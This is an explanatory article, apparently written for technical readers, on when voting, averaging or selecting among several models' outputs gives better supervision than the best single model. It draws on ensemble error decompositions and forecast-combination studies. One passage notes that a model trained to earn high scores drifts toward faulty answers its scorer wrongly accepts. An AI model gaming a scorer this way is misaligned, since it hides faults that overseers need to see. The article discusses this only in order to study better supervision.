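# When Selecting Among Many Models' Outputs Gives Better Supervision Than Any Single Model

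## What it means for a group of models to supervise better than its best member

In machine learning, supervision is the information that a model learns from or that people use to judge it. It can take the form of labels (this proof is valid, that one is not), scores (7 out of 10 for this summary) or demonstrations (worked examples for the model to imitate). A developer often has several sources of supervision for the same data. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, mention models of different sizes, hand-written rules, several model judges and human specialists. The developer can average the sources' outputs, take a vote, or use a procedure to choose among them. Using several sources takes more resources than using only the best one, so it should produce better supervision than that source would alone.

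Whether a group of models can supervise better than its best member matters in practice to anyone who labels data with language models. It also matters for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on work that unaided people cannot judge reliably. One proposal it bears on is iterated amplification, which would build a stronger overseer from many calls to the current model and then train the next model to match that overseer.

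### Three models and ten questions

Take three models and ten questions with known answers. A 1 in the table marks a correct answer and a 0 a wrong one.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
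| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
| Oracle selector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% |

The three models are the *members*. Together with a rule for combining their outputs, they form an *ensemble*. The *average member* scores 60%, the mean of 80%, 60% and 40%. Picking one of the three answers at random each time would give the same expected score. The *best member* is Model A, at 80%.

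A majority vote returns the answer that at least two of the three members give. It scores 70%, better than the average member and worse than Model A. On question 9 the vote corrects A, because B and C are both right. On questions 7 and 8 only A is right, and the vote loses A's correct answer. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, calls these two events rescue and harm. Kim counted them in every trio from a pool of 30 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that harm was 2.72 times as common as rescue. On two other tests, with pools of 22 and 20 models, the ratios were 3.30 and 3.93. The invented table, with two harms to one rescue, is therefore more favorable to voting than these results.

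All three models get question 10 wrong. On each of the other nine, at least one model is correct, and this share of questions, 90%, is the *coverage*. An *oracle selector* is a hypothetical judge that always picks a correct answer when a model has given one, so its accuracy equals the coverage. No such judge is available, but its accuracy is an upper bound for real selectors.

### Averaging, voting and picking

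*Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, applies the word "ensemble" to systems that send each question to one model before any model has answered, systems that merge the models' text while they are still writing, and systems that work on finished answers. Finished answers can be used in three different ways.

Averaging works only on numbers, and it usually returns a number that no member gave. If the true value is 100 and two models estimate 90 and 108, their average of 99 is closer than either estimate. Voting works only when answers can match. A *majority* vote requires more than half the members to agree, while a *plurality* vote takes the most common answer. If two of five members agree and the other three each give a different answer, there is a plurality winner but no majority. Picking keeps one member's whole output and discards the rest. It is the natural choice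 for essays and computer programs, which can't be averaged and are unlikely to match.

The *selector* is whatever picks among the models' outputs. It may be a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs), a language model acting as judge, or a person. Real selectors reject some correct outputs and accept some faulty ones. A test suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 20% of faulty ones has a *true acceptance rate* of 95% and a *false acceptance rate* of 20%.

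Voting and picking have a limit that averaging does not. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any rule that always returns one of the members' answers must fail on the questions that every member gets wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed the coverage. This limit is often well above the best member's accuracy. In Chen's pool of 15 models, the best scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro and the oracle selector scored 97.0%.

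That room for improvement is hard to use. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) expresses the chance of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists (coverage) times the probability that the selector picks it if it exists. More candidates raise the first probability but don't necessarily raise the second. An earlier study, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), drew many answers to each problem from one model and found that the accuracy of voting and reward models levelled off well below coverage. In Iyengar's analysis of samples released with that study, a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached 98% coverage on a set of mathematics problems, while the accuracy of a majority vote over the same answers stayed near 43%.

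### Choosing once or choosing every time

Someone who tests the three models and then uses Model A for everything chooses once, while a selector chooses again for each question. Computer scientists who study solvers for hard search problems have long distinguished these two tasks. In *Automated Algorithm Selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2018) call the first per-set selection, which yields the "single best solver", and the second per-instance selection, whose unreachable ideal is the oracle selector. They measure a real selector by how much of the performance gap between the single best solver and the oracle it closes. For combinatorial problems, leading selectors had closed between 25% and 96% of that gap.

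In the table that gap is one question, but a selector can beat A only by choosing correctly on every question where the choice matters. All three models are right on questions 1 and 2 and wrong on question 10, so the choice matters only on the other seven. A is right on six of those, so a selector that chooses correctly on six only ties with always trusting A.

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) gives a real example of the same pattern. It compared seven published models on 555 four-option questions. The best model scored 95.3%, a plurality vote 88.6% and the oracle selector 99.8%. Nee and colleagues then built a selector that adds up the models' answers, giving more weight to models with a better record in the question's subject. They estimated each record without the question being scored or its near-duplicates. The selector scored 96.2%. They report this as recovering 67.7% of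 the distance from plurality to oracle, which is correct, but the gain looks large because plurality scored well below the best model. Measured from the best model, as Kerschke and colleagues would measure it, the selector closed 0.9 of 4.5 points, a fifth of the gap, and the 0.9 points amount to about five questions.

### Three bars

Whether a group supervises "better" therefore depends on whether it is compared with its average member, its best member, or a model trained on clean labels, meaning labels that are all correct.

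Beating the average member is the weakest standard, and ensembles often meet it without matching the best member. The vote in the table scores 70%, against 60% for the average member and 80% for the best. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) reports the same pattern on ten benchmarks, using ensembles of five language models picked because they differ in how they produce text. The average member answered 65.5% of questions correctly, a majority vote 72.4%, a plurality vote 78.1% and the best member 84.7%. Plurality is the fairer comparison with a single model, because a majority vote leaves many questions unanswered and each of those counts as a miss. Someone who can tell which member is best would get 6.6 more questions right in every 100 by using that member alone than by using the plurality vote.

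An ensemble that beats its best member can still fall short of the clean-label bar, which applies when another model, the *student*, learns from the ensemble's output. Suppose a very good selector reaches the full 90% in the table and so beats Model A. If it labels 1,000 training questions, about 100 of the labels will be wrong. A student trained on the selector's labels might answer 88% of new questions correctly, compared with 93% if it had been trained on correct labels (both figures are invented).

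The clean-label bar also depends on the student. A small student might reach only 65% even with perfect labels, in which case the vote's 70% would exceed the bar but still not match Model A. Li and Cai prove a version of this for a simple class of students. They show that beating the combined labels a student learned from, beating the best supervisor, and matching a student trained on clean labels do not imply one another.

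For most of the evidence on ensembles, the best member is the right baseline, because the alternative to an ensemble is usually one good model. The clean-label baseline is appropriate when a developer could buy correct labels and is deciding whether they are worth the cost.

### Finding the best member on other questions

Strictly speaking, the ten questions in the table don't justify calling Model A the best member. If three models each answer any question correctly with probability 70%, independently of one another, the highest of their three scores on a ten-question test will average about 8.2, because the highest score reflects luck as well as ability. An ensemble that has to beat that score is held to a standard that no single model would reliably meet on the next ten questions. Using one set of questions to identify the best member and another to compare it with the ensemble avoids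 this problem.

Choosing the best member on separate questions makes a sizable difference. When Kim chose it on the same questions used for scoring, a vote of three models beat it in 9.95%, 4.68% and 0.61% of trios on the three tests. When Kim chose it on a random half of the questions and scored the other half, the shares rose to 16.15%, 12.81% and 3.42%. Even with this correction, voting lost to the best member in the large majority of trios.

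An ensemble can also look better than it is when its members are chosen in hindsight. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that a vote among twelve models scored 88.0% on medical questions, against 88.3% for the best single model, at 10.2 times the cost. A search through every possible committee found a four-model committee that scored 89.4%. But the search used the same questions the committees were scored on, and nobody could have known beforehand which four models to choose.

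Coverage also depends partly on luck. If a single model is right 70% of the time, three independent runs of it would have a coverage of 97%, even though the three "members" have identical abilities. An oracle's lead over the best member is therefore weak evidence that the members have different strengths. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) is about telling real specialisation from sampling noise.

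### Why errors in supervision matter more

A wrong label can affect every later answer of the model that learns from it, and how much damage wrong labels do depends on their pattern. If 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong at random, the mistakes have no consistent pattern, and a capable student may learn the rule behind the other 900. It can then end up more accurate than its own labels, which researchers call *weak-to-strong generalization* when the student is the stronger model. If the 100 wrong labels all come from the same error, such as treating confident prose as correct, the student will probably learn that error, and more labels from the same source will reinforce it.

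A model trained to earn high scores shifts toward answers the scorer accepts, including faulty ones. A judge that passes one faulty answer in fifty looks reliable on ordinary answers, but much less reliable after training has made that kind of faulty answer common. When supervision is used only to evaluate a model, an error can hide a fault that people needed to see. In all of these uses, an ensemble helps most if it removes the errors its members share, which voting cannot do.

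### When errors coincide

Some statistics make "shared" precise. A wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Model B is wrong on 40% of the questions and Model C on 60%. *Variance* is the average squared distance of the values from their mean, and it measures how widely they spread. B's mean is 0.4. Its six right answers lie 0.4 from that mean and its four wrong answers lie 0.6 from it, which gives a variance of 0.24. C has the same variance.

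*Covariance* measures whether two quantities move together. If the errors of B and C were independent, both would be wrong on 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the questions. In the table both are wrong on 30% of them (questions 7, 8 and 10), and the excess, 0.06, is the covariance. *Correlation* rescales the covariance by the spread of the two quantities, so that 1 means they always move together and 0 means they have no linear relation. The *error correlation* of B and C is 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25.

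Averaged over all three pairs the error correlation is only 0.083, since A's errors barely track those of the others. A common rule of thumb turns such a figure into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of members and $\bar\rho$ their mean error correlation. The three models in the table count as 2.57 votes. The seven real models of Nee and colleagues, with a mean error correlation of 0.285, count as 2.58.

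For a vote of three there is also an exact account. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the best member, $D$ the share of questions on which two members are both wrong, averaged over the three pairs, and $F$ the share on which all three are wrong. The vote's gain over the best member is then

$$G = 1 - B - 3D + 2F.$$

The vote fails on every question that two or more members get wrong. Adding up the errors shared by each of the three pairs counts three times each question that all three members miss. The vote loses that question only once, so when the total is subtracted, two of the three counts have to be added back. With the table's figures, the result is 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.1, so the vote trails Model A by ten points.

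### Three conditions

Whether a group supervises better than its best member depends partly on how the members differ, both in overall accuracy and in the questions each is good at. Combining members that always give the same answers gains nothing. When one member is far more accurate than the others, a vote can fall further below that member's accuracy.

The vote's accuracy also depends on how much the models' errors overlap. Rearranging the zeros in the table can change the vote's score without changing any model's accuracy. If all three models miss one question together and no two of them miss any other question together, the vote scores 90% and beats Model A. If C is wrong wherever A or B is wrong, and A and B are never wrong together, the vote scores only 40%. But in that second arrangement at least one of A and B is right on every question, so coverage is 100% and an oracle selector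 would get a perfect score.

The selector's accuracy depends on how well it chooses among the answers that coverage provides. In the rearranged table, as in the original, picking a model at random for each question gives 60%, the average member's accuracy, and always following Model A gives 80%. To gain the remaining 20 points, a selector must identify the two questions on which A is wrong and B is right.

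## Averaging: how shared and separate errors decide the gain

When models output numbers, such as scores, forecasts or probabilities, simple algebra gives the exact effect of averaging on *squared error*, the square of the distance between an estimate and the truth. It shows when the average is more accurate than the best single model and how much shared errors limit the gain. This algebra doesn't apply to right-or-wrong answers, where disagreement among the models can help or hurt.

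### The spread around the average

Let $t$ be the true value, $f_i$ the estimate of member $i$, and $\bar f$ the average of all $N$ estimates. A member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the truth:

$$f_i - t = (f_i - \bar f) + (\bar f - t).$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(f_i - t)^2 = (f_i - \bar f)^2 + 2(f_i - \bar f)(\bar f - t) + (\bar f - t)^2.$$

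Now take the mean over all members. The middle term vanishes, because the members' deviations from their own average add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

$$(\bar f - t)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - t)^2 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread around the average. *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1995) derived this equation for groups of neural networks and called the spread the *ambiguity*, so the result is known as the ambiguity decomposition.

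The earlier estimates of 90 and 108 for a true value of 100 have squared errors of 100 and 64, with a mean of 82. Each estimate lies 9 from the average of 99, so the spread is 81, and the average's squared error is 82 − 81 = 1.

The spread is never negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. It can be larger than the best member's, though. If the two estimates are 101 and 109, their average is 105 and its squared error is 25. That is lower than the members' mean of 41 but much higher than the best member's 1.

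Making the members disagree more doesn't necessarily improve their average, because more spread usually comes with larger individual errors. If the true value is 100, estimates of 99 and 101 have a spread of 1 and a mean squared error of 1, while estimates of 80 and 120 have a spread of 400 and a mean squared error of 400. Both pairs average to 100, so the extra disagreement doesn't make the average more accurate. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) shows in general that the two terms on the right of the equation share a component that cancels in the subtraction, so a developer can't maximize the spread without affecting the members' own errors.

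Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the true value, which makes it useful in practice. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to decide which examples were worth labeling. They trained five small networks on a simple function, measured the networks' disagreement at 800 random inputs, added the input with the most disagreement to the training set, and repeated the process. The networks learned the function better than they did with randomly chosen examples. The members' mean squared error at an input is always at least as large as the spread there, but it can be large even when the spread is small, since the members may agree on a wrong value.

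### Bias, variance and covariance

A second decomposition, which covers errors over many questions instead of one, separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves. A member's *bias* is its mean error, so a model whose estimates are 2 too high on average has a bias of 2. Variance and covariance mean the same as before, but are now computed from numerical errors instead of ones and zeros.

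The mean square of any quantity equals the square of its mean plus its variance. Applied to the error of the average, $\bar e = \bar f - t$, this gives

$$E[\bar e^2] = (E[\bar e])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

where $E$ stands for the mean over questions. The mean of $\bar e$ is the mean of the members' biases, $\bar b$. The variance of an average of $N$ errors is the sum of all $N$ variances and all $N(N-1)$ covariances between different members, divided by $N^2$. With $\bar v$ for the mean variance and $\bar c$ for the mean covariance, the result is

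$$E[\bar e^2] = \bar b^2 + \frac{1}{N}\bar v + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\bar c.$$

Ueda and Nakano (1996) introduced this decomposition to machine learning in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*. They averaged over possible training runs, whereas the version above averages over questions, but the algebra is the same. Brown and colleagues point out that the economist Harry Markowitz had published an equivalent formula for investment portfolios in 1952. Buying shares in more companies spreads an investor's risk but can't remove the risk that all the shares have in common.

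If three unbiased members have errors with variance 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.5) = 0.67. The variance falls to 0.55 with ten such members and 0.505 with a hundred, but never below 0.5, because adding members shrinks only the term divided by $N$. A single member's variance is 1.5 times that of the three-member average, and 1.5 is also the effective number of votes for three members with a correlation of 0.5. The effective-votes rule of thumb is exact for averages of unbiased, equally accurate members.

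Averaging does not reduce a bias that all members share. If all three members' estimates are also 2 too high on average, each member has a mean squared error of 4 + 1 = 5. Averaging the three lowers it to 4.67, and averaging an unlimited number of such members would lower it only to 4.5. The members' disagreement does not reveal the bias, because shifting every estimate by the same amount leaves their spread unchanged.

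Biases in opposite directions cancel, which is a reason to combine models of different kinds. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that averaging models from one family, which differ only through chance in training, leaves their bias unchanged. Models from different families can have different biases, and their average then has less bias than its members have on average. In one of their experiments, on predicting Californian house prices, a single decision tree had a squared error of 0.47, and an average of thirty deeper trees had 0.30, of which about 0.28 was bias. Averaging had removed almost all the variance, so adding more trees of the same kind could hardly reduce the error.

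Shared error can be a large part of the total for current AI models too. *Wrong Together* (2026), a study of AI models that simulate users, found that 58% of the variance in their errors was shared across the simulators, and that 65% of this shared part was constant across countries. Disagreement among the models also identified bad estimates better for differences between two quantities (AUC 0.87) than for absolute levels (AUC 0.71). AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen bad estimate shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 would be guesswork. A constant shared bias would explain the gap, since it distorts a level without causing disagreement but cancels out when one quantity is subtracted from another.

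### When an average beats its best member

An average beats its best member when the three terms of the decomposition add up to less than that member's own mean squared error. This always happens when the members are unbiased, equally accurate and less than perfectly correlated, but it is harder to achieve when their accuracy differs.

Consider two unbiased members whose errors have *standard deviations* (the square roots of their variances) of 1 and 2. Let $\rho$ be the correlation of their errors and $w$ the weight on the worse member, which leaves $1-w$ for the better one. The combination has the variance

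$$V(w) = (1-w)^2 + 4w^2 + 4\rho\,w(1-w).$$

At $w = 0$ the combination is the better member, with a variance of 1. The slope of $V$ there is $4\rho - 2$, so giving the worse member a little weight reduces the error only if $\rho$ is below 0.5. For any two unbiased members, the threshold for $\rho$ is the better member's standard deviation divided by the worse one's. The best weight here is $w = (1-2\rho)/(5-4\rho)$.

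With equal weights, the variance is $1.25 + \rho$, which is below 1 only if $\rho$ is below −0.25. The members would have to err in opposite directions fairly often, which is unlikely for models trained on similar data.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the worse member | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
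| 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

The negative weight in the last row means subtracting part of the worse member's estimate. At a correlation of 0.8, the worse member tends to make the same mistakes as the better one, but larger, so subtracting some of its estimate helps to correct them. Krogh and Vedelsby, who don't allow negative weights, note that a member can be so inaccurate, or so correlated with the others, that its best weight is zero.

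Adding weak members helps if their errors are separate. Suppose one member's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and nine others' have 2. If no errors are correlated, the equal-weight average of all ten has a variance of 0.37, much better than the best member's 1. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1.99, about twice the best member's. The best weights are then zero for all nine weaker members, and adding more members like them would not improve the result.

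For any number of unbiased members, let $C$ be the table (matrix) that holds each member's error variance on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The combination with weights $w$ has the variance $w^\top C w$. Minimizing it while keeping the sum of the weights at 1 gives

$$w^* = \frac{C^{-1}\mathbf 1}{\mathbf 1^\top C^{-1}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$. At these weights every member's error has the same covariance with the error of the combination. If one member's covariance were lower than another's, moving some weight toward it would reduce the variance further. When the errors are uncorrelated, the formula makes each weight proportional to one over the member's variance, which gives the 0.8 and 0.2 of the two-member example.

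This approach comes from forecasting. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 publications, reports that many regard a 1969 article by Bates and Granger as the founding work. Later researchers modeled the errors of all the forecasts together, which leads to the general formula. Clemen and Winkler (1986) observe that a plain average treats the forecasts as interchangeable. Equal weights still often do better in practice than weights computed from an estimate of $C$, because forecasters have to make that estimate from a limited record, which introduces errors.

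### Right-or-wrong answers

With squared error, the gain over the average member equals the spread of the members' predictions, whatever the true value is. With right-or-wrong answers, the same disagreement can make voting better or worse than the average member, depending on which answer is correct. Suppose three members answer a yes-or-no question, two with "yes" and one with "no". If "yes" is correct, majority voting reduces the error rate from the members' average of one third to zero, but if "no" is correct, it raises the error rate from two thirds to one.

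Wood and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when each answer is scored only as right or wrong. Whatever rule combines the members' outputs, the gain over the average member depends on the correct answers as well as the outputs. They connect this result to an earlier distinction between *good diversity*, where a minority dissents from a correct majority, and *bad diversity*, where a minority dissents from a wrong one.

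Models A, B and C split two to one on seven of the ten questions, and the majority was right on five of those and wrong on two. The vote gains a third of a question over the average member each time the majority is right in a split, and loses a third each time it is wrong. The net gain is one question in ten, which is the difference between the vote's 70% and the average member's 60%.

*When are ensembles really effective?* (Theisen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a vote can do worse than its average member, with up to twice the error rate. Suppose 49% of the members are always right, and the other 51% all fail on the same fifth of the questions. The average member is wrong on 10.2% of questions, but the vote is wrong on 20%.

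Theisen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call *competence*, which requires that majorities within any given margin be correct at least as often as they are wrong. Under this condition, a vote never does worse than the average member. They also prove that the fraction of the average member's errors a vote can remove is at most the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, divided by the average member's error rate. If the average member is wrong on 20% of questions and two random members disagree on 10%, the vote can remove at most half of the average member's errors. Frequent disagreement therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain if the members also make many errors.

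In the experiments, competence held almost everywhere, with slight violations on two small language datasets. Voting helped much less once each member was flexible enough to fit its training data perfectly. For example, ensembles of 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained from different random starting points, disagreed little relative to their error and gained little on all seven language tasks. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, kept their gains. These gains are all measured against the average member. The average member is close to the best one when the members are copies of one model that differ only by chance, but it is much worse than the best when the models are unequal.

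Disagreement is also an unreliable guide to which answers need checking. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) simulated classifiers that assign probabilities to answers. It compared reviewing the 10% of cases where the classifiers disagreed most with reviewing the 10% where their average probability was most uncertain. Reviewing by disagreement caught fewer errors in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points. Classifiers can disagree noticeably while supporting the same answer, as when they give "yes" probabilities of 70%, 85% and 99%.

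### Does diversity beat ability?

The decompositions suggest that a weaker member with separate errors can help more than a stronger one that repeats the others' mistakes. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, make the much bolder claim that diversity beats ability. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, supporters have cited the work in a brief to the US Supreme Court.

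Hong and Page's simulation places 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a value, and the task is to find the highest value. Each problem solver is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 20, such as 12, 4 and 13, which makes 6,840 possible solvers. A solver looks ahead by each of its steps in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads higher. Ten randomly chosen solvers working together did better than the ten with the highest individual scores. Hong and Page argue that this happens because the best solvers in a large pool tend to be similar, so they get stuck in the same places.

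They also proved a theorem meant to explain the result. Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that one solver is best, that extra copies of a solver add nothing, and that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on its answer. It follows almost immediately that all the solvers together always succeed, while any number of copies of the best one sometimes fail.

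The theorem compares these two groups because it draws solvers with replacement. In Thompson's example with six solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. An employer choosing among real applicants has no such copies. Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published, in which solvers move back and forth between two points of equal value without ever reaching the top. Adding the assumption that no two points have the same value repairs the theorem.

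Thompson reproduced the simulation result but disputed its cause. Hong and Page measure the diversity of two solvers by the number of positions in which their lists differ. Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity by this measure, and every one did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson therefore attributed the random group's success to randomness.

That test counts against the measure more than against Hong and Page's explanation. In the one run that Thompson lists in full, the ten best solvers use only ten of the twenty step sizes between them, and several have the same three numbers in a different order. A sample random group uses nineteen. A group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher, so nineteen step sizes give it more ways to keep climbing than ten. The published measure does not capture most of this difference. The best group scores 120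 points and the random group 131, out of a possible 135. Ten solvers could score 135 with only ten step sizes among them.

Later studies support a narrower conclusion than "diversity trumps ability." *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) answers Page's reply to Thompson, gives further counterexamples, and revises the theorem's assumptions to compare ability and diversity fairly. Under the revised assumptions, it proves the opposite, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the original models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence about when.

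Even where the simulation result holds, it concerns a different process from averaging. Page's *Making the Difference* attributes the benefit in problem solving to combinations of tools, not to the portfolio effect, in which separate errors cancel. The solvers in the model can also read the exact value of every point they visit, which supervisors usually can't do. The group therefore always knows which member's suggestion is better, and a wrong suggestion does no harm. Program tests or computer-checked proofs can come close to this, but essay grading and much data labeling have no such check.

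## What the study of forecasting found about combining and choosing

Forecasters, like models that label or score data, have to commit to an estimate before anyone can check it. Their forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened, and economists and psychologists have used decades of these records to compare averaging everyone's forecasts, following the person with the best record, and averaging the forecasts of a few people with good records. They can also see in hindsight who did best, but nobody could have used that knowledge at the time.

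### The forecast combination puzzle

Weighting forecasts equally often works better in practice than estimating the weights, a result that economists call the *forecast combination puzzle*. Timmermann's *Forecast Combinations* reports this result and also that combinations often beat the single model that looked best beforehand.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to errors in the estimated weights. A small calculation shows how these errors can use up the gain. Take two unbiased forecasters whose errors have variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.5, and let $w$ be the weight on the better one. The variance of the combination is

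$$V(w) = V^* + D\,(w - w^*)^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the best weight, $V^*$ is the variance at that weight, and $D$ is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Here $D$ = 1 + 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 1.5, $w^*$ is two thirds and $V^*$ is 0.833. Equal weights miss the best weight by one sixth. That costs 1.5 × (1/6)² = 0.042, so the plain average has a variance of 0.875.

A weight estimated from $n$ past questions will also be too high or too low. On average, this error adds $D$ times the variance of the estimated weight to the combination's variance. For a weight fitted by least squares, the added variance is roughly $V^*/n$. With 10 past questions, the combination's variance is about 0.917, which is worse than the plain average. With 20, the two methods tie, and with 100, the estimated weight does better, at 0.842.

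Estimating the weights adds more variance when there are more forecasters. Ten forecasters have nine free weights, so the same approximation gives an added variance of $9V^*/n$. With 30 past questions, that is 30% of the best possible variance, and the true increase is larger because the record is so short.

Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues work out the general case in *The forecast combination puzzle*. If the weights come from the same data as the forecasts, the combination can be biased even when every forecast is unbiased, and it is not guaranteed to beat the best individual forecast. They also simulate pairs of forecasts a million times, estimating the weights from 30 observations. The table gives error variances for two of their settings. The variance of the better forecast alone is calculated from the components they report.

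| Method | Equally accurate forecasts | One forecast much better |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecast alone | 1.19 | 2.32 |
| Equal weights | 1.03 | 2.71 |
| Estimated weights, using covariances | 1.07 | 2.28 |
| Estimated weights, ignoring covariances | 1.03 | 2.32 |

Smith and Wallis's results support ignoring the covariances between forecast errors when estimating combination weights. This leaves fewer quantities to estimate, so the combined forecast is almost as accurate as one with equal weights when the individual forecasts are equally accurate, and it keeps most of the gain over equal weights when they aren't. But where one forecast was much better, using it alone would have done just as well, and even weights estimated with the covariances included improved on that forecast by less than 2%.

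The number of past judgments needed to trust a weighted average over a simple one depends on the case. *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, by Huang, Broomell and Golman, offers a test of whether there are enough.

### One expert, a few, or everyone

A short record is also a poor guide to who will do best next. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey for the second half of 2005. Sohn's forecasts for the following six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

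Mannes and colleagues propose ranking forecasters by their records and taking a plain average of the top few, a compromise they later called a *select crowd*. The ranking only decides who is included, so it doesn't need to be very accurate.

They tested this on 40 sets of laboratory data, in which nearly 1,400 participants estimated quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators, which professional economists made between 1969 and 2009. The table shows error relative to the average judge's, which is set to 1. "Top few" is the mean result for groups of two to ten.

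| Whose estimate to use | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge last time | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Best judge on the longer record | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average of everyone | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of the top few last time | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Average of the top few on the longer record | 0.58 | 0.76 |

The researchers used earlier questions to identify the best judge, which made the comparison fair. The average of all judges beat the judge with the best longer record in 27 of the 40 laboratory sets and on all six economic indicators. Select crowds beat the best judge by a wide margin and the full average by a smaller one. Reliably beating the full average took a group of seven, chosen on the longer record, for the laboratory estimates, but only the three economists who had been most accurate the previous time for the economic forecasts.

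The published version of this work, *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), used simulations and 90 archival data sets and found that groups of five did well in a wide range of settings. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes one of the study's results. Among professional economists, the average forecast of the ten with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than that of the whole panel, and adding more forecasters made the average worse.

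The best policy depends on how much the members differ in skill and how strongly their errors correlate. The next table applies the variance formula for averages to ten unbiased members whose ranking is known with certainty. The standard deviations of their errors rise in equal steps from 1.00 to 1.18 in the narrow case and from 1.0 to 2.8 in the wide case.

| Spread in skill | Error correlation | Best member | Average of top three | Average of all ten |
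|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | **0.33** |
| Narrow | 0.8 | 1.00 | **0.90** | 0.97 |
| Wide | 0.2 | 1.00 | **0.68** | 1.04 |
| Wide | 0.8 | **1.00** | 1.25 | 2.97 |

Averaging everyone's forecasts works best when the members are similar in skill and make mostly different errors. Relying on one expert works best when skill varies widely and the members make largely the same errors, and averaging a few members works best in between. Uncertainty about the ranking weakens the case for relying on one expert, because the member who seems best may be ordinary. Mannes and colleagues likewise recommend averaging when differences in skill are small to moderate, when estimates often fall on both sides of the truth, and when it is hard to tell who is best.

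A study of interest-rate forecasts shows how hard it is to beat the average without hindsight. Over 24 half-yearly surveys, the average of eleven economists' forecasts missed the three-month Treasury bill rate by 0.48 percentage points. Three of the eleven did better, but it was clear which three only afterwards. Following the top two from the previous survey gave an error of 0.51, the top three 0.47, and a group of six 0.46. Eighty students chose which economists to follow, with a cash bonus for accuracy, and only 16 of them beat the plain average. When students could choose only one economist or all eleven, they chose one 80% of the time.

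Ranking people by individual accuracy also doesn't show whether they improve the group's forecast. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* measures each judge's contribution relative to the group, drops those who don't contribute positively and weights the rest. With 1,233 judges forecasting almost 200 current events, this method beat both the plain average and weights based on individual accuracy. Such weighting is more practical for a group with a long record on many shared questions than for a new one.

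### Extremizing

Averaging forecasts treats the disagreement between them as error. But forecasters can also disagree because they know different things, and then the average may be too cautious. *Extremizing* corrects this by pushing the average away from one half.

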